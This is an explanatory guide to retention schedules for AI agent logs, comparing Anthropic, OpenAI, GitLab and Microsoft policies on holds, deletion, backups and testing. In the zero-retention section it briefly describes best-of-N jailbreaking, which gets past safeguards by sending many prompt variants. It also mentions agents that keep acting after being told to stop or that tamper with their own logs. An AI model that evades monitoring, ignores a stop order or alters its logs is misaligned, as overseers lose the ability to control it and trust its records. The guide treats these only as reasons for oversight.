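Starting the retention period at termination is sensible for a holiday booking, but some missions have no natural end. Suppose an agent files invoices from a shared mailbox "until further notice", and company policy is to delete the full log 30 days after termination. If the mission starts in January 2026 and is still running in January 2029, the company has three years of suppliers' emails in the log, and the 30-day period has not yet started.

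Claude Tag lets a company's staff use Claude in Slack. If a routine in Claude Tag hasn't ended, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it. Anthropic also keeps session transcripts until someone deletes them, unless the customer has set a retention period, which requires the Enterprise plan.

A maximum mission duration limits how long any log entry is kept. If a mission can last at most D days and the company deletes its log R days after termination, no entry can be older than D + R days. With a maximum of 90 days and a retention period of 30, the limit is 120 days. The mission expires on day 90, and the agent needs a new approval to continue. The renewal must not copy the old log into the new mission, because the old entries would then be kept past the limit. The agent might still need some information from the old mission, such as the list of suppliers, but not every email they sent.

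The drawback is that someone has to approve the same work about four times a year and may soon do so without reading it. The invoices will also stop if nobody approves the renewal, so the agent should ask for it a week or two before the mission expires.

The company could instead count the retention period from when it records each entry. This keeps entries from building up even if missions have no maximum duration, but it deletes the earliest entries of a long mission while it is still running. The person server might then lose an approval it needs to evaluate the agent's next request. For long missions, a reasonable compromise is to count from the time of recording for prompts and web pages, and from the mission's termination for the approved text, its updates and the permission decisions.

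### A layered schedule

The travel company can combine rows of the table. It could keep full content briefly, a reduced record for longer, and the full logs of suspicious missions longest.

| Layer | Contents | Period after termination | Missions held | What the layer loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full log | Prompts, replies, reasoning traces, tool outputs | 30 days | 30,000 | All of this content, for the 30% of incidents that surface later |
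| Reduced record | Approvals, actions, times, amounts, software version, a code for the user | 365 days | 365,000 | What the agent read and how it interpreted it |
| Flagged missions | The full log without passport and health details | Two years | 7,300 | Problems that nobody thought to flag |

If a traveller complains on day 200 that the agent booked the wrong week, the reduced record shows which dates the agent booked and who approved them, but not whether the hotel's page was misleading or the agent misread it. The company can probably settle the complaint but may be unable to fix the cause.

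Suppose the company flags ten missions a day, for instance because the agent paid twice or tried to use a tool it wasn't allowed to use, and keeps their logs for two years. It would then hold 7,300 flagged logs, 7,000 more than it would hold anyway. If the flags catch a third of the missions whose problems are discovered late, and those problems are discovered within two years, the company has full logs for 80 incidents out of 100 instead of 70. Keeping every log for 180 days would cover 20 more incidents rather than ten, but would add 150,000 logs.

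This works only if the flags are good. The company should also keep a small random sample of unflagged missions, so that investigators can see what the flags missed and what a normal mission looks like.

GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, publishes a schedule with a similar structure. Its *Records Retention & Disposal* sets minimum periods of 60 days for activity logs from critical systems, one year for production audit logs, and three years for security alerts and for messages to customers about incidents. The schedule gives no number of days for backups or for temporary files containing personal data. An agent operator should set a period for both, because forgotten personal data often ends up there.

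### Access, holds and deletion

Each layer needs its own access rule. Customer support might see the reduced record, while only a named investigator with an open case can read prompts. The company should also log who reads the logs. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that when a business customer queries its users' activity through the compliance service, the query itself creates a record. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes a signed, append-only log of access to retained content, which customers can check without relying on Anthropic's main systems.

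The policy should name the person who can place a hold, the events that require one and the person who can release it.

Deletion has to remove the data, and archiving often doesn't. Anthropic's *Session operations* describes archiving and deleting an agent's session as separate operations, and according to Anthropic, an archived Claude Tag session keeps its full transcript. Deletion can also leave copies behind. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat doesn't delete files the user saved separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

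Backups can keep data past the stated retention period. If a company deletes its live logs on day 30 and overwrites the backups 30 days later, the data remains until day 60. The company can either tell people that deletion takes 60 days or delete the live logs sooner.

The deletion record should explain the gap without repeating the deleted text. It should last at least as long as the mission's longest-lived record, so that an auditor who finds the reduced record on day 300 can tell that the full log expired on schedule.

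### What Anthropic and OpenAI keep

A model provider's copy can sometimes fill a gap in the operator's own log. As of early December 2026, two large providers have these default retention periods:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| API | Up to 30 days; at least 30 for its most capable models | Up to 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs |
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
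| Agents the provider hosts | Until the customer deletes the transcript | Until the customer deletes the stored data; 30 days for abuse-monitoring logs |
| Flagged use | Up to two years for content, up to seven for safety scores | Longer than 30 days if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to prevent harm |

Anthropic's pages on API data retention differ slightly. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. *API and data retention* says it doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for Covered Models, its name for its most capable models. Anthropic might therefore have no copy when a customer looks into a three-week-old mission, so an operator that may need the prompts should log them itself.

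OpenAI separates abuse-monitoring logs, which help it detect misuse, from application state, which is the data a feature stores in order to work. Deleting one doesn't necessarily delete the other. The Responses API, which developers use to get replies from OpenAI's models, stores those replies for at least 30 days by default.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if consumers let the company train on their chats, it may keep another, de-identified copy in its training systems for up to five years. It also keeps data attached to feedback, such as a thumbs-down, for five years.

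The retention periods for hosted agents matter most here. Both providers keep an agent's stored session until the customer deletes it, so transcripts build up by default. Having many transcripts doesn't guarantee good evidence, however. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, an employer's compliance logs included conversations with the agent but not its individual actions. OpenAI also allowed itself 90 days to remove deleted chats and screenshots from that product, three times its usual period.

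The cloud browser in ChatGPT Work now does similar jobs. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that a signed-in session stays available for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it. Someone who signs in so the agent can compare electricity plans should therefore clear the session afterwards and decide separately what to do with the chat.

### Zero data retention

A zero data retention agreement keeps a customer's prompts and replies out of any later breach of the provider's storage, but it also leaves investigators without a second copy. If the operator's own log is missing or the agent has tampered with it, nobody may be able to reconstruct what the model received.

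Anthropic has restricted these agreements for its strongest models. Since June 2026, it has required 30 days of retention for Covered Models, and the current list in *Covered Models* includes Claude Fable 5.2. The reason, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. A monitor that examines each prompt and then discards it may miss the pattern.

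Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this policy with OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) accepts that some risks appear only across several interactions, such as an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. But under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing system, the customer stores the content and automated systems search it for patterns. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

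Anthropic has since announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud account, encrypted with their own keys, and they receive the alerts. Until the system was ready, Anthropic offered eligible customers zero data retention on some Covered Models.

"Zero" in both systems refers to what the provider stores. The customer still keeps the prompts for a time, which is better for an internal investigation than having no copy, and is responsible for access, legal holds and deletion. An outsider harmed by the agent may be worse off than if the provider stored them, because the company that ran the agent controls the evidence and decides whether to share it.

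Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years even if the customer has such an agreement. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, and can withdraw zero retention for a particular customer and model while it investigates a severe risk. The agreements don't cover some features, including OpenAI's hosted agents and most of Anthropic's. Anthropic tells customers not to rely on the API to block ineligible features, so a programmer who adds a file-upload feature can accidentally create a stored copy.

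The operator also has to check what data is retained by any company between it and the model. According to a reply in *Retention of cloud agent sessions*, a thread on the coding tool Cursor's forum, zero retention covered the data sent to the AI model but not the transcripts and machine snapshots that Cursor stored to run its cloud agents. Users could archive these sessions but could not delete them themselves.

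### Microsoft's template

Microsoft's *Record Retention Policy for AI Governance Artifacts*, written for its Agent Governance Toolkit, is a useful starting point because it sets different retention periods for different kinds of records. It sets 90 days for session snapshots and technical traces, three years for audit log entries and approval decisions, and five years for incident reports. The policy also forbids deletion during a legal hold or an active investigation, restricts access, and requires an index so that staff can find archived records.

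The legal references in Microsoft's policy need checking before anyone copies them. The policy cites Article 12(2) of the EU AI Act as a basis for keeping audit logs for three years, and elsewhere for at least six months. Article 12 sets neither period; the six-month minimum comes from Articles 19 and 26. A company may have good reasons to keep a log for three years, but it shouldn't tell customers that Article 12 requires it. The policy also gives the number of Colorado's AI Act as SB 21-169, which is a 2021 law about insurers' use of consumer data. The AI Act was SB 24-205.

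The schedule sets minimum retention periods but gives no purposes or maximums. If a regulator's requirement differs from the schedule, Microsoft recommends following whichever is longer. It also recommends, in a single line, balancing erasure requests against retention obligations, but doesn't explain how. A European company would have to add a purpose and a maximum period for each record.

Several of the retention periods run for the "lifetime of agent" plus three years. If a company keeps updating the same agent for ten years, it will keep the first identity record for thirteen. Counting the three years from the day the company retires each version of the agent would avoid that.

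Microsoft's sample settings keep audit logs in unchangeable storage for 1,095 days, which would interfere with erasure requests unless the company using them stores only hashes and encrypted text there.

The separate record of what the company deleted, when and by whom lasts only one year. If the company deletes an entry in month 2, the record of that deletion could be gone by month 15, while the surrounding entries remain until month 36. Microsoft also requires an audit log entry for each deletion, and a company using the template should ensure that entry includes the same details.

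### Several holders, sub-agents and departing customers

Investigators can see the whole mission only while every party still has its logs. Suppose the travel company keeps full logs for 30 days and the person server keeps its log for a year, but the hotel site deletes its access logs after 14 days. If a traveller complains on day 20, the hotel site will already have deleted the best evidence of a duplicate request.

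The holders' retention periods can differ, and may have to, so the travel company should list each holder's period and a contact for urgent preservation requests. When the mission ends, the company can copy the few outside records that are likely to matter, such as the hotel's payment reference. Contracts with suppliers should require them to act on both holds and deletion requests, using the mission's hash to find the right records.

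A sub-agent's log should usually expire when the parent mission's log does. Otherwise, a sub-agent that compares hotels on the first day of a 90-day mission could lose its log before the parent makes the booking. The parent's log would then contain the recommendation without the prices behind it. When a user deletes a chat, Anthropic also deletes any session that Claude started from it. This avoids orphaned records, but it also lets the user delete the work of several agents with one click. An operator that needs the evidence should copy the record of the sub-agents' actions into a log that the user can't delete before this happens.

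A retention policy also needs to cover people who leave. When an employer removes someone from a ChatGPT workspace, access ends immediately, but what happens to their data depends on the plan, the feature and the workspace's policy, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Anthropic still includes a removed user's data in the organisation's exports, which is sensible because employees shouldn't be able to erase evidence of misconduct by resigning.

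If a whole company leaves the service, cancelling the subscription may not delete its logs. Anthropic states that letting a Claude Tag plan lapse deletes nothing by itself. Under the GDPR, a supplier's contract to process personal data for a customer must let the customer choose whether the data is returned or deleted when the service ends. While its administrators can still sign in, the customer should end its missions, export any logs it still needs, check for holds and then ask the supplier to delete its copies.

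### Keeping some logs longer before anything goes wrong

Ezell and colleagues recommend longer retention periods for risky uses even before an incident, including when an agent views information related to weapons. For the travel company, the triggers might be payments above €1,000 or the first month after a change of model. The company should write these triggers down in advance and check how many missions they cover. If they cover half of all missions, the longer period has largely become the standard one.

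Risky missions often involve the most sensitive data. An agent arranging medical treatment abroad handles both large payments and diagnoses, and the payments don't justify keeping the diagnoses for longer. The company can keep its record of the agent's actions for longer and still delete the medical details on the short schedule.

For long-term memory, the operator should follow a different rule and keep the source of each saved note for as long as the agent can use the note, so that an investigator can still trace a false note to its source. The source's retention period can start when the agent deletes the note.

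### Who decides, and how to test it

The manager responsible for the agent's work should own the retention schedule but set it with investigators, who know how late problems surface, and privacy lawyers, who know the legal limits. The lawyers handling disputes should control legal holds. A data protection officer should advise on the retention periods but not choose them, because the officer later has to check whether they are lawful. The team that runs the agent shouldn't be able to shorten a period or release a hold by itself, since the log may contain evidence of the team's mistakes. At GitLab, staff who own a control define the procedure, and security assurance managers approve significant changes and exceptions.

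A change to the retention period needs a second person's approval, even though it is only one setting. In its enterprise products, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period. If an administrator shortens the period, all data older than the new limit is due for permanent deletion as soon as the administrator saves the change. The removal can take several days, but Anthropic warns customers not to count on that time to reverse a mistake.

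To test the policy, the company can run invented missions that contain no real person's data. Each should include a phrase that appears nowhere else, such as "heron umbrella 4471", so that testers can search for it. If full logs are kept for 30 days, four missions would cover the main cases.

| Test | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Leave the first mission alone | Testers can retrieve the full log on day 29; on day 31 they find only the reduced record |
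| Put the second on hold on day 10 | The full log survives past day 30 and disappears after the release |
| Ask for erasure of one detail in the third | The detail disappears, and the rest of the log still passes its integrity check |
| Restore an old backup containing the fourth | The system repeats the deletion before anyone can use the restored data |

The retrieval test should start with what a real investigator would have, such as the date and amount on a card statement. Someone who didn't build the system should try to find the mission and work out what the agent did, and the company should record how long it takes. The tester shouldn't be given the mission's hash, because finding the mission is the hardest part.

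Deleted data can remain in backups after a search stops finding it. For example, OpenAI's compliance service can return a "File not found" error for a deleted ChatGPT file while a backup keeps the file for up to 30 more days. The company should therefore search its own backups after they are due to expire and ask suppliers to confirm deletion in writing. It should also keep one test mission for the full 365 days to check that staff can still open and understand a reduced record after a year of software changes.
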